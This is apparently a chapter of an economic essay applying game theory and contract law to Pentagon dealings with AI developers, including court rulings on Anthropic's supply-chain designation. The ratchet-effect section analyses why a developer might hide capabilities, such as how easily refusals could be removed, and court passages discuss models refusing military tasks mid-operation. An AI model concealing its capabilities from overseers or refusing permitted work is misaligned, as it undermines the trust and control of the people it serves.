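Most of the games discussed so far end after one or two moves, but the Pentagon and its AI suppliers deal with each other year after year. A government that breaks its word today may lose next year's deal, so a promise that would fail in a single encounter can hold in a long relationship. Whether it holds depends largely on whether the relationship has a known end and who will be in office at that point.

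### Repeating the keep-or-revise game

In the keep-or-revise game, the government gets 3 by keeping the agreed terms and 5 by revising them, so the developer declines and both get nothing. Now suppose they play the game every year with no known end, and the developer serves until the government first revises the terms, then never again. Let d be the weight the government puts on next year's benefits compared with this year's. Keeping the terms every year is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, or 3/(1 − d). Revising them brings 5 once and nothing afterwards. The government therefore keeps the terms if 3/(1 − d) ≥ 5, that is, if d is at least 0.4.

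The weight an official gives to next year's benefits depends on both his patience and the chance that he will still be dealing with the developer. If he values next year's benefits at 90% of this year's and that chance is 50%, the weight is 0.45, which is just enough for him to keep the terms. If the chance falls to 40%, the weight is 0.36 and he revises them.

The government must also be worse off without the developer. If it can turn to a rival whose model is worth 2 a year, revising the deal brings it 5 that year and 2 in every later year, so d must be at least two-thirds for it to keep the deal. By signing up eight other suppliers in 2026, the Pentagon reduced what it would lose by breaking its agreement with any one of them, unless the others would take the breach as a warning about their own contracts.

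A long future makes terms easier to enforce but can make them harder to agree on, as Fearon argues in a later article, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. Suppose a developer could get an extra 0.5 a year by holding out for one year, but would lose 3 in earnings while it waited. The better terms would be worth only 1 over a two-year agreement, so it should sign at once, but 5 over a ten-year agreement, so it would hold out.

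### When both sides know which round is last

If both sides know that the relationship will end after ten years, the government has no later deal to lose in year ten. It would revise the terms that year, so the developer would decline the deal. Nothing the government does in year nine can then affect year ten, so it would revise the terms in year nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

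An end date in a contract doesn't have this effect if the two sides may renew. If each contract counts as one round, and the government cares as much about the next contract as about this one, a 40% chance of renewal each time is enough to make it keep the terms.

Two sides can cooperate at first even when both know when their dealings will end. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied a repeated game in which each player does better in any single round by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither cheated. They assumed that one player sees a small chance that the other follows "tit for tat", which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. A player who doesn't follow that rule gains by pretending to, because cheating unprovoked would reveal the pretence and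 end the cooperation. They proved that the number of rounds with any cheating has an upper limit, which depends on that small chance but not on the length of the game.

Similar reasoning shows how the deal can hold for most of the ten-year version of the keep-or-revise game. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that officials are honest and will always keep the terms, and opportunistic officials care equally about every year. The opportunists then keep the terms for the first eight years and, in year nine, keep them with probability one-third. If the terms are kept in year nine, the developer's estimate that officials are honest rises to 25%. That leaves it indifferent between serving and declining, and it serves in year ten with probability 40%. Opportunists get 5 from revising in year nine. Keeping the terms gets them 3 plus a 40% chance of another 5, which is also worth 5.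 If the initial chance of honesty is only 1%, opportunists still keep the terms for the first six years.

During the safe years, honest and opportunistic officials behave alike, so the developer can't tell which kind it is dealing with. A government's good early record is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave near the end of the relationship.

Kreps and colleagues find that when both players can cheat, doubt about only one player's payoffs leaves both cheating throughout. If each suspects that the other might prefer mutual cooperation, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but they may also fail to cooperate at all. A player can cooperate even when he knows that his opponent is only pretending to follow tit for tat, provided the opponent isn't sure that he knows.

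Doubt about the end date can also help. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that cooperation becomes possible when players fall even very slightly short of shared certainty about the number of rounds. Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which the theory of Kreps and colleagues predicted people's play well.

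### How long should a contract last?

A long contract protects a supplier that has to spend money upfront. Suppose adapting a model costs a developer 6, and the contract pays it 3 a year above its running costs. Once the contract ends, the government can push the price down to those running costs. The developer loses 3 on a one-year contract, breaks even on a two-year one and earns 3 on a three-year one. Goetz, Yatsenko and colleagues (2019), in *The Dynamics of Productive Assets, Contract Duration and Holdup*, describe the same problem for licensees, who are likely to invest too little in improving an asset if the licence is short and the owner won't commit to paying for improvements. Compensation can therefore partly replace a long term. In the example, a one-year contract with a payment of 3 for non-renewal would also let the developer break even.

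The disadvantage of a long contract is that its terms go out of date. The parties could revise them constantly, but finding out what has changed costs money. Harris and Holmstrom (1987), in *On the Duration of Agreements*, use this cost to explain why a borrower and a lender sign for several periods at a time but not indefinitely. Suppose each new agreement costs the two sides 3 in total, and outdated terms cost them nothing in the first year, 1 in the second, 2 in the third and 3 in the fourth. The average yearly cost is then 3 for one-year contracts, 2 for two-year and three-year contracts, and 2.25 for four-year contracts.

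*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) studies treaties whose effects the parties can learn only through experience. The less certain they are about who will gain how much, the more useful it is to sign for a limited time and then renegotiate. Renegotiation is less useful when outcomes also vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, because the parties then learn less from experience. The paper's main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had an initial term of 25 years. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

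An AI contract has both features. Nobody can be sure in advance what a new model will be worth to an army, and events can make its value hard to measure. For example, anyone comparing Claude with its replacements had to allow for the effects of the war with Iran.

In Koremenos's model, the parties renegotiate because they have learned something, and their bargaining power stays the same. Bargaining power is unlikely to stay the same between a government and a frontier developer. If the government has found a second supplier since signing, or the developer has pulled ahead of its rivals, the side that has gained power can use the renewal to demand a larger share of the benefits.

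A short term protects a buyer only if the buyer can leave without too much disruption. The British government could use a break clause in 2027 to end its £330 million contract with Palantir for a health service data platform. Ministers will reportedly extend the contract because a review found that using the clause would be too disruptive, according to Banner and Backbone. They plan to look for a British alternative that might replace Palantir in two years. Some hospitals on the health service's list of beneficiaries say they don't use the platform, although officials say that nearly 140 hospital trusts have reported benefits.

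### Why a supplier may hide what it can do

Short contracts can give a supplier a reason to hide how efficient it is. Suppose a job costs a fast developer 2 and a slow one 4, and the government can't tell which kind it has hired. The first contract pays 4, plus a bonus of 1 for early delivery. The second contract, for a similar job, will pay whatever the government then believes the job costs. If a fast developer delivers early, it earns 3 on the first contract and nothing on the second, because the government now knows its costs. It does better by taking its time, which earns it 2 on each contract, or 4 in total.

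Economists call this the ratchet effect, because good performance raises what the buyer will demand next time. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole) studies it in centrally planned economies, where planners revised firms' incentives after seeing what the firms could produce. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) mentions Levi's garment workers who hid inventories to avoid looking too productive.

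A larger bonus may not solve the problem. With a bonus of 2.5, the fast developer would deliver early and earn 4.5. But a slow developer that could meet the deadline by spending an extra 2 would also deliver early, earn 0.5 and then turn down the second contract. The government could no longer tell from early delivery which kind of developer it had hired. Laffont and Tirole prove that, in their model, no incentive scheme in the first contract can make every type of firm reveal itself.

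The result depends on the government being unable to promise how it will use what it learns. Laffont and Tirole justify this assumption partly on the grounds that "the current administration cannot bind future ones". If the government could make such a promise, it would do best to offer the same contract twice and ignore what it learned the first time. Patience doesn't remove the difficulty. Gerardi and Maestri, in *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, find that even a very patient employer offers productive and unproductive workers the same contract if it thinks productive ones are rare.

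In their July 2025 contracts with the Pentagon, all four developers agreed to brief the department on how their models performed, what the models might soon be used for and what risks the next ones might bring. The ratchet effect gives developers a reason to withhold this information. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports these terms from records the outlet obtained through a lawsuit.

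The ratchet effect is probably weak for a model's general abilities, because developers want to impress other customers and investors. Laffont and Tirole likewise note that a firm in a competitive market may try to prove that it is efficient. A developer has more reason to hide facts that mainly help the government bargain, such as how cheaply it can run a model on secure networks or how easily it can stop the model from refusing military requests.

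One of the documents The Intercept received described OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" for certain military uses. According to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, OpenAI told The Intercept that this was a Pentagon draft and that it had rejected the wording, and the Pentagon said that no active contract contained the phrase. A developer that expects more such requests might prefer not to show how easily it could meet them.

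Anthropic's exception for fully autonomous weapons creates a similar incentive to hide progress, because proof that its models had become reliable would weaken the case for the exception. Amodei's offer of joint research suggests that he wasn't trying to hide any, but both sides would find it easier to share test results if they had agreed beforehand what would happen after a good result.

### Waiting for the next government

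A developer that dislikes its home country's administration has to wait until the next election for a possible replacement, and it doesn't know who will win. Suppose the developer loses 2 a year by holding out for better terms, and there is a 1/2 probability that a successor will offer terms worth 3 more a year for four years. The expected gain from the successor's terms is then 6 (1/2 × 3 × 4). Waiting is worthwhile with two years left, when the developer would lose 4, but with three years left it would lose 6 and only break even. The last column of the table shows how much worse waiting is if the chance of a better successor is only one in three.

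| Years until the successor takes office | Cost of holding out | Average net gain if the chance is 1/2 | Average net gain if the chance is 1/3 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 8 | −2 | −4 |

An administration therefore has the most power over a reluctant developer at the start of its term. Later in the term, it can compensate by increasing what the developer loses each year by holding out. If that loss is 3 a year instead of 2, then with two years left, a developer with an even chance of a better successor only breaks even by holding out.

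The example assumes that signing now would tie the developer to the current terms throughout the successor's time in office. If the contract ended on the day the successor took over, the developer could sign now, avoid the losses from holding out and still ask the new government for better terms. An administration that wants a reluctant developer to sign might therefore do better to offer a shorter contract than a higher price. A shorter contract would not persuade a developer that objects to the uses themselves, or one that expects never to regain the restrictions it gives up.

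The next government could also impose worse terms. If those terms were worth 3 less a year the other half of the time, the expected gain would be zero and waiting would never be worthwhile. A developer that fears this wants a long contract now, provided it thinks the next government will honour it.

Officials can look ahead to the same date. As they get closer to leaving office, they have less reason to protect a reputation that only their successors will use. Career staff and the governing party usually stay longer, so the weight officials give to later years need not fall to zero, but it may fall below the 0.4 needed in the keep-or-revise game.

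### The US calendar to January 2029

The four July 2025 awards were for two years, according to Maginative's *Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI just scored the DoD’s Biggest AI Deal Yet*, but their conditions weren't fixed for that period. The Intercept reports that the Pentagon and the companies amended the contracts as the work expanded, and that the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out while negotiating one of these amendments. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Google, xAI and OpenAI had all accepted an "all lawful uses" term by February 2026, seven months after the awards. OpenAI kept its standard safeguards in the version it supplied for GenAI.mil. A developer that expects to need amendments can't assume the government will wait until the end date to reopen the terms.

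If the other three companies' awards run their full course, they end in July 2027, 18 months before the presidential term does. Another two-year agreement would last until July 2029, six months into the next presidency. A company that hoped for a friendlier successor would prefer an 18-month renewal, while one that was happy with the current terms would want the two-year one. How far an outgoing administration can bind the next depends partly on the law.

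When President Trump and Hegseth issued their orders on 27 February 2026, the presidential term had just under 2.9 years left. At a loss of 2 a year, a company waiting for the term to end would have lost 5.8, only slightly less than the expected gain of 6. By late November 2026, two years and two months remained, and the further loss from waiting had fallen to 4.3. These numbers are invented, so they can't show whether Anthropic was right to refuse, but they illustrate why a company that has held out for nine months may be less willing to give in than it was at the start. It can't recover what it has already lost, and it has less time left to wait.

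Anthropic can afford to wait after its November listing, but it now has public shareholders, who may be less patient than its founders. Freedom Bunker reports that the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and were trading at around $87.63 before the market opened the next morning, the day of Michael's CNBC interview. The report does not show that his remarks caused the fall.

The Congress elected in November 2026 could change Anthropic's position before the presidency changes hands. Democrats won both chambers and will take control in January 2027, according to Banner and Backbone. Congress can change the law on which an "any lawful use" term depends, though Democrats won't choose who runs the Pentagon. If Congress banned the mass analysis of purchased data about Americans, for example, Anthropic would have less need for its surveillance exception.

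The most obvious place for such a rule is the annual defence policy bill, since both the House and Senate versions contain provisions on AI. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate has not voted on its own, and one analyst expects the bill to be delayed until early 2027. The President could also veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

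A short wait can be worthwhile for a developer even if the law it is waiting for is unlikely to pass. Suppose two years of the presidential term remain, and there is a one-in-four chance that Congress will change the law after one year. If the change would bring the developer 3 more a year for the following five years, the developer would gain 3.75 on average, more than the 2 it would lose by waiting a year.

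The new Congress may also affect how much suppliers expect to earn by staying on good terms with the Pentagon. The administration planned to spend $1.5 trillion on defence in fiscal 2027, while Adam Smith, the Democrat likely to chair the House Armed Services Committee, wants to hold spending to $1 trillion. A former congressional investigator expects Democrats to examine no-bid contracts and policy on AI and drones. Officials who expect to explain a decision under oath may treat suppliers more carefully.

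### Does fast progress make long terms worthless?

Vincent reported that Michael thinks the lead among developers may change as often as every week. If so, a government that commits to one model for five years will probably spend most of that time with an inferior product. But progress can also make each new agreement more expensive, because the buyer has to test and certify a new model and the developer has to adapt it. The table applies both effects to the earlier example of contract length.

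| Contract length | Average yearly cost at the original pace | If terms go out of date twice as fast | If each new agreement also costs twice as much |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 year | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 years | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 years | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 years | 2.25 | 3.75 | 4.5 |

If terms go out of date faster but nothing else changes, a two-year contract becomes clearly better than a three-year one. If each new agreement also costs twice as much, the two lengths are equally good again. The best length therefore depends on whether progress adds more to the losses from outdated terms than to the cost of new agreements. Governments could safely shorten their contracts if they found cheaper ways to test and certify models.

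Progress also changes the temptation to break a promise. If the benefits grow by 50% each round, a government has more to lose by ending the relationship, and the weight it must put on the next round falls from 0.4 to 0.27. But if one new model raises the gain from revising the terms to 20 while the benefit of keeping them stays at 3 a round, the weight must be at least 0.85. A developer that expects a jump like this can't rely on the government's wish to renew, and needs protection that will still be in force when the new model arrives.

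Different parts of a deal can last for different lengths of time. *Contracting on time* describes an agreement between General Motors and Fisher Body, which made car bodies. The agreement gave the Fisher brothers a share of profits and half the voting rights for five years, and required exclusive dealing for ten. The four younger brothers had guaranteed jobs for five years, and the two elder ones had seven-year contracts that they could leave after five.

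A government and an AI developer could set prices and choose models every year, but agree on notice periods, audit rights and dispute procedures for much longer. How long a usage restriction lasts could depend on the reason for it. If the reason is that models are unreliable, the two sides could review the restriction whenever a new model passes agreed tests. A restriction on domestic surveillance would have to last at least until Congress settled the law, and Anthropic might want to keep the restriction longer if it disliked the result.

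## Can a government bind itself towards a developer?

A developer that wants lasting usage restrictions or audit rights needs some reason to think the government will honour them after the officials who signed them have left. Governments find it hard to give that assurance, because they make and enforce the rules that would bind them.

### Why even a well-meaning government breaks its word

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government may break its promises even if it is neither greedy nor short-sighted. One of their examples is patents. Suppose an invention costs 6 to develop. With a patent, the price keeps some people from using it, so its benefits are worth 8, of which the inventor gets 7 and the users 1. Without a patent, everyone uses it and the benefits rise to 10, all for the users. Once the invention exists, a government that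 cares equally about everybody prefers 10 to 8 and cancels the patent. Inventors who expect this never spend the 6, and the country misses out on a net gain of 2.

Economists call it time inconsistency when the best policy to announce beforehand is no longer the best one to carry out afterwards. An official may sincerely believe that limits on domestic surveillance are worth accepting in exchange for a better AI model. Once the model is running on government networks and an attack seems imminent, the same official may believe just as sincerely that respecting those limits would be irresponsible. Because both views can be sincere, choosing more public-spirited officials wouldn't necessarily help.

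Kydland and Prescott proposed making rules slow to change. For example, Congress could pass rules that take effect only after two years, so that nobody could change a rule in time to act on a temptation they already faced. But the proposal allowed an exception for emergencies, which is when a defence ministry is most likely to want to break a commitment to a developer.

Raymond Vernon's book on multinational companies, *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), describes a similar problem, which he called the obsolescing bargain. Suppose a mine costs 10 to open and has an even chance of producing 40 or nothing. The company needs to keep at least 20 of the 40 to break even on average, so the host government agrees to that share. If the mine succeeds, the company appears to have doubled its money at the country's expense. The company can't move the mine, and the government no longer needs to persuade anyone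 to take the original risk, so it raises taxes or demands a share of the company.

Like mines, data centres are exposed to broken government promises because their owners can't move them. AI models are less exposed if the government wants the next model as well as the current one. A developer that expects to stay several months ahead of its rivals can still withhold its next model, whereas a mining company has already delivered most of what the host government wanted from it.

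### Courts and divided power

A government can make its promises more believable by giving other people the power to enforce them. Douglass North and Barry Weingast made this argument about England in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). The Stuart kings had forced people to lend them money, repaid it late and dismissed judges who got in their way. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise money, and judges became harder to remove. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Interest on its long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s. Lenders may have been slow to trust the new institutions, though, since Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh later found that British borrowing stayed expensive for about four decades after the revolution.

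Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller applied the idea to telephone companies in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994), which compares five countries. Once a company has built its network, a regulator can exploit the company by lowering the prices it may charge. Levy and Spiller concluded that private investors need limits on the regulator's discretion, obstacles to changing those limits, and institutions that enforce both. Jamaica met these conditions with a licence that worked like a contract and would be upheld by independent courts.

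The United States has independent courts and a divided government, which may make its promises more credible. But its laws give officials wide discretion over defence suppliers, and its government contract law protects those suppliers less than private contract law would.

### What can a supplier recover from the US government?

Most federal contracts let the government end them whenever doing so is in its interest, a right lawyers call termination for convenience. The supplier generally recovers the cost of the work done and a reasonable profit on that work, but not the profit it expected from the rest of the contract. It can recover more if it proves that officials acted in bad faith, but courts presume good faith and suppliers seldom prove otherwise. Some agreements, including many of the Pentagon's prototype deals, fall outside the standard procurement rules and set their own terms for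 ending early.

In the keep-or-revise game, each side gets 3 if the government keeps the terms. If the government revises them, it gets 5 and the developer gets −1. Suppose the government can also end the contract by repaying the developer's costs, which leaves the developer with 0. If the government has another supplier ready, it can threaten to end the contract unless the developer accepts the revised terms and a payment of 1. Accepting leaves the developer no worse off than losing the contract, and the government gets 4 instead of 3. If ending the contract meant paying the developer the full 3 it had expected, the developer could reject any offer worth less than 3. The government would then have to pay it 4 to accept the revision and would keep only 1, so it would leave the terms alone.

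The Supreme Court came close to this second rule in *United States v. Winstar* (1996). During the savings bank crisis of the 1980s, regulators persuaded healthy banks to take over failing ones by letting them count an accounting item called goodwill towards the capital they had to hold. Congress largely ended this treatment in 1989, and many of the banks fell short of the requirement. Seven of the nine justices held that the government had to pay damages. In the main opinion, Justice Souter explained that the regulators had promised that the government would bear the loss if the law changed, not that the law would stay the same.

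A developer could ask for a similar promise, under which the government stays free to exclude the developer or forbid its restrictions, but must pay if it does either. This doesn't require Congress or a future President to give up any power, so it is much easier to enforce than a promise never to act.

The sovereign acts doctrine limits this protection. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a buyer of government silk lost money because another part of the government had stopped railways from carrying silk while the price was falling. The Supreme Court held that the United States does not have to compensate its contract partners for losses caused by its "public and general" acts. Souter's opinion in *Winstar* added that a law aimed largely at the government's own contracts does not count as such an act.

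A presidential memorandum issued in June 2026 shows how the doctrine could affect AI developers. It required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. A developer whose contract allowed it to withdraw or change its model might have lost a valuable right. But because the rule applies to vendors in general, a court might treat it like the silk embargo and award the developer nothing.

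Damages are also a poor remedy when an agency breaks a usage restriction. If an agency used a model for forbidden surveillance, the people under surveillance would suffer most of the harm, and the developer might struggle to show that it had lost any money. Secrecy might also prevent the developer from presenting its evidence. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that when state secrets prevent a court from judging a contractor's defence, the court should leave both sides where they were before the lawsuit. A developer should therefore prefer a fixed payment triggered by an event it can observe, such as exclusion from a contract, over a right to sue about what happens on classified networks.

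European developers rely even more on their contracts. Constantin notes that the European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a developer there would have no regulator to appeal to.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is harder to avoid by contract. It lets the President require companies to put defence orders ahead of their other business, and wilful refusal is a crime. Most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them. Federal regulations generally let a company reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or wants something the company doesn't supply, although the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were regular terms of sale, and that Claude without them was a different product. The government could have replied that it wanted the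 same model. Hegseth never invoked the Act, so no court had to decide between these arguments.

### What did the courts decide about Anthropic?

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and the company challenged the designations in different courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard the case about section 3252 of the military code, along with Anthropic's challenge to the President's order and Hegseth's public ban. The appeals court in Washington heard the case about the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

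| Date in 2026 | Decision | What the government could still do |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Lin suspends the two February orders and the section 3252 designation | Stop using Claude by lawful means and enforce the other designation |
| 8 April | The appeals court refuses to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act | Keep removing Claude and bar it from defence contractors' Pentagon work |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most claims | Choose other suppliers and end its dealings with Anthropic lawfully |
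| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one | Exclude Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain |

The March injunction restored the situation as it stood on 27 February, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said the order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled.

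In August, Lin decided the case on several grounds. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment because Anthropic's criticism was a substantial reason for the punishment. To avoid that finding, officials had to show that they *would* have done the same if Anthropic had said nothing, not just that they *could* have.

The Fifth Amendment also entitled Anthropic to a hearing before the government acted. According to Mondaq, the judge found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, which Anthropic could have "readily dispelled". The government conceded that Hegseth had no authority to stop military contractors from doing any business with the company.

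Congress put several checks into section 3252. The Secretary must consult procurement officials, state in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain the risk to congressional committees. The Pentagon's own rules also require a risk assessment by its intelligence under secretary. Lin found no evidence of which less intrusive measures the department had considered, and the government conceded that it had made procedural errors. These are the kind of limits that Levy and Spiller recommend, but they caused no delay in March, and officials compiled almost the whole record in two days.

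Lin also distinguished between the government as a customer and as a sovereign. As a customer, the government may give some weight to what its contractors say, and courts allow it more leeway when it cancels or declines to award a contract. She held that the measures against Anthropic went well beyond that and were an exercise of sovereign power. Acting as a sovereign can therefore help the government in a contract case, where it may avoid paying damages, but hurt it in a free speech case.

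Anthropic lost one claim, that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers. The judgment in its favor also covered eight other agencies' final orders to stop using its products, according to MeriTalk.

The Washington court was interpreting the 2018 Act, which defines the risk more broadly than Section 3252. Section 3252 covers sabotage or subversion of a system by "an adversary", while the 2018 Act covers "any person" who may sabotage it "or otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. The judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s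 blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that they worried an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Constantin reports that she read the 2018 Act more narrowly because its history concerns hostile states, not contractors that openly enforce their own terms. Under her reading, the Pentagon could stop buying from such a contractor but could not treat it as a security threat under the Act.

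The majority's reading could apply to almost any developer, since almost all of them train their models to refuse some requests. A Secretary would still have to find that the risk was significant and that no milder measure would do, but the majority accepted those findings in Anthropic's case.

The two rulings are partly compatible because they interpret different statutes. The Associated Press quotes the Washington majority as having "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The rulings are harder to reconcile on retaliation, which Lin found in the parallel designation and the majority rejected in its own case.

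On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, Foretek reported. The court had not yet announced whether it would rehear the case.

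### Why winning in court may not deter the next breach

A legal limit protects a developer only if the government can't achieve the same result by another route. In the keep-or-revise game, where any penalty above 2 deters a breach, suppose the government could breach using either of two statutes, one with a penalty of 3 for misuse and the other with a penalty of 1. It would use the second and get 4, instead of the 3 it gets by keeping the agreement, so the first statute's penalty wouldn't deter it. Lin's ruling removed one basis for excluding Anthropic from Pentagon work, but the Pentagon could continue to exclude it under the other.

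Judges usually can't award money in cases like these, because the law that lets people challenge federal agencies allows orders to stop or undo an action but not damages. If the government revises the terms of a one-year contract and a court restores the original terms after six months, the government gets the higher benefit for half the year and the agreed one for the rest. Its total is 4, which is still more than it would have received by keeping its word. Legal costs and embarrassment reduce that gain, but the court's order doesn't make the government give it back.

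Courts also hesitate to intervene during a war. When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the Pentagon obtained AI in an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By the time the court ruled on the merits, the designation had been in force for almost seven months and the Pentagon had moved most of its work to other models, which the court could not have reversed even if Anthropic had won.

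The litigation still made acting against a supplier more burdensome for officials, who had to disclose their emails, give up part of their technical case and explain why they kept negotiating with a company they called hostile. The next Secretary will probably keep better records and say less on social media, which may make an unjustified designation harder to carry out but also harder to challenge.

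### Eighteen days of export controls

The government can interrupt a developer's business without using procurement law. Its export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lasted from 12 to 30 June. Constantin describes the controls as an order to suspend the two models and reports that developers in India lost access overnight.

A developer has less legal protection against export controls than it had against either designation. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the ordinary rules for challenging agencies in court, though a company can still raise constitutional claims. A court would also have had little time to help. According to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*, Judge Lin quickly issued her March injunction, 17 days after Anthropic sued, but delayed its effect for a week. At the same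 speed, relief from the export controls would have come about six days after they ended.

Lifting the controls did not by itself commit the government to keeping them off, because the Commerce Department kept the power to impose them again. Suppose a foreign company gains $4 million a year by using an American model instead of a local one, but would lose $20 million if it lost access without warning. It should switch to the local model if it thinks the chance of another suspension is above one in five a year. The developer would then lose a customer even if the government never used the power again. The department could reduce the company's potential loss by guaranteeing existing customers a notice period, and it could do so without giving up its power to control exports.

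### What if a developer can't tell how strongly the government is bound?

A government may know that breaking a particular promise would seriously harm it, because its lawyers have studied the contract and the statutes. If the developer can't verify this, the government may get no benefit from its commitment. Li (2026) proves in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* that, under certain conditions, every buyer does only as well as it would if suppliers knew it was the least committed buyer possible.

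A simplified procurement example shows how this happens. An agency offers a developer a price for each unit of work, and each unit is worth 10 to the agency. The developer's total cost is half the square of the number of units, so if it trusts the agency to pay, the number of units it supplies equals the price. It supplies 5 units at a price of 5, or 2 units at a price of 2. After delivery, the agency can refuse to pay and incur a penalty that nobody receives.

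| | Weakly bound agency | Strongly bound agency |
|---|---:|---:|
| Penalty for refusing to pay | 4 | 25 |
| Price it offers if the developer knows the penalty | 2 | 5 |
| Its gain if the developer knows the penalty | 16 | 25 |
| Its gain if the penalty is hidden | 16 | 16 |

At a price of 5, an agency owes 25, so only a strongly bound one would pay. If the developer trusted every offer of 5, a weakly bound agency would make the same offer, receive work worth 50, refuse to pay and keep 46 after the penalty. The developer therefore can't take a generous offer as proof that the agency will honour it.

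Perhaps both kinds of agency could offer a price of 5 and let the developer allow for the risk of not being paid. If the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that the agency is strongly bound, it supplies 4 units. The strongly bound agency then gains 20 and the weakly bound one 36. But if an agency offered 3.9 instead and the developer believed the offer, the developer would supply 3.9 units. A strongly bound agency's gain would rise to 23.8. A weakly bound agency's gain would fall slightly, to 35, because it never pays the price and cares only about the amount of work.

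Only a strongly bound agency could gain from offering 3.9, so the developer should believe the offer, and the arrangement at 5 collapses. Li proves that every arrangement in which some buyers pay and others cheat collapses in the same way. Both agencies end up offering 2 and gaining 16. The strongly bound agency would have been better off staying at 5. But once the price is 2, any offer that would help the strongly bound agency would help a weakly bound one even more, so the developer has reason to distrust the offer.

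The result depends on these assumptions:

- The size of the penalty is the only thing the government knows and the developer doesn't, and the government can't prove it before signing.
- More work from the developer makes the government more tempted to break the contract, and a broken contract no longer entitles the developer to the agreed price.
- The two sides deal with each other only once.
- When the developer sees an unexpected offer, it rules out any kind of government that could not possibly gain from making it.
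- In the procurement case, the developer chooses a definite amount of work and doesn't randomise.

The assumption of a single deal fits the Pentagon and its suppliers worst. Li points out that in earlier models of repeated dealings, a buyer's private information does affect the contract. The theorem also depends heavily on the fourth assumption, because without it the arrangement at 5 could survive. The theorem is more useful for a first contract, or for a promise that matters mainly in a rare emergency, than for routine renewals. Even in those cases, developers can learn something about the penalties from published laws and court rulings.

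Li concludes from the theorem that disclosure helps only if it improves the worst case. If the government shows that its penalty for refusing to pay is at least 9, it can credibly offer a price of 3 and gain 21. If it shows only that the chance of a strong penalty has risen from 80% to 90%, its gain stays at 16, because the developer still can't rule out a weak one. In a related version of the model, Li finds that trade stops altogether if the buyer's outside option is better than a deal on the worst-case terms. A strongly bound agency with an alternative worth 18 would choose that alternative, although an open and credible deal would have brought it 25.

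After the September ruling, a cautious developer has to treat exclusion under the 2018 Act as part of its worst case. An official's assurance that the Pentagon won't use the Act again does little to change that, but Congress could change it by narrowing the Act's definition of manipulation. The Pentagon could also promise a fixed payment to any developer it excludes over contract restrictions the Pentagon had accepted. Federal officials generally can't promise open-ended sums that Congress hasn't funded, so the payment would need a cap, set high enough to outweigh what the Pentagon expected to gain from the exclusion.

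## Can a developer bind itself towards a government?

A fixed payment for exclusion would protect a developer from the Pentagon, but it would not help an officer who fears that a model will fail during an operation. A developer could refuse a new use, train its next model to decline tasks that the current one performs, block requests on a service it runs, or stop supplying models. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, complains of the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and filed a brief supporting the Pentagon.

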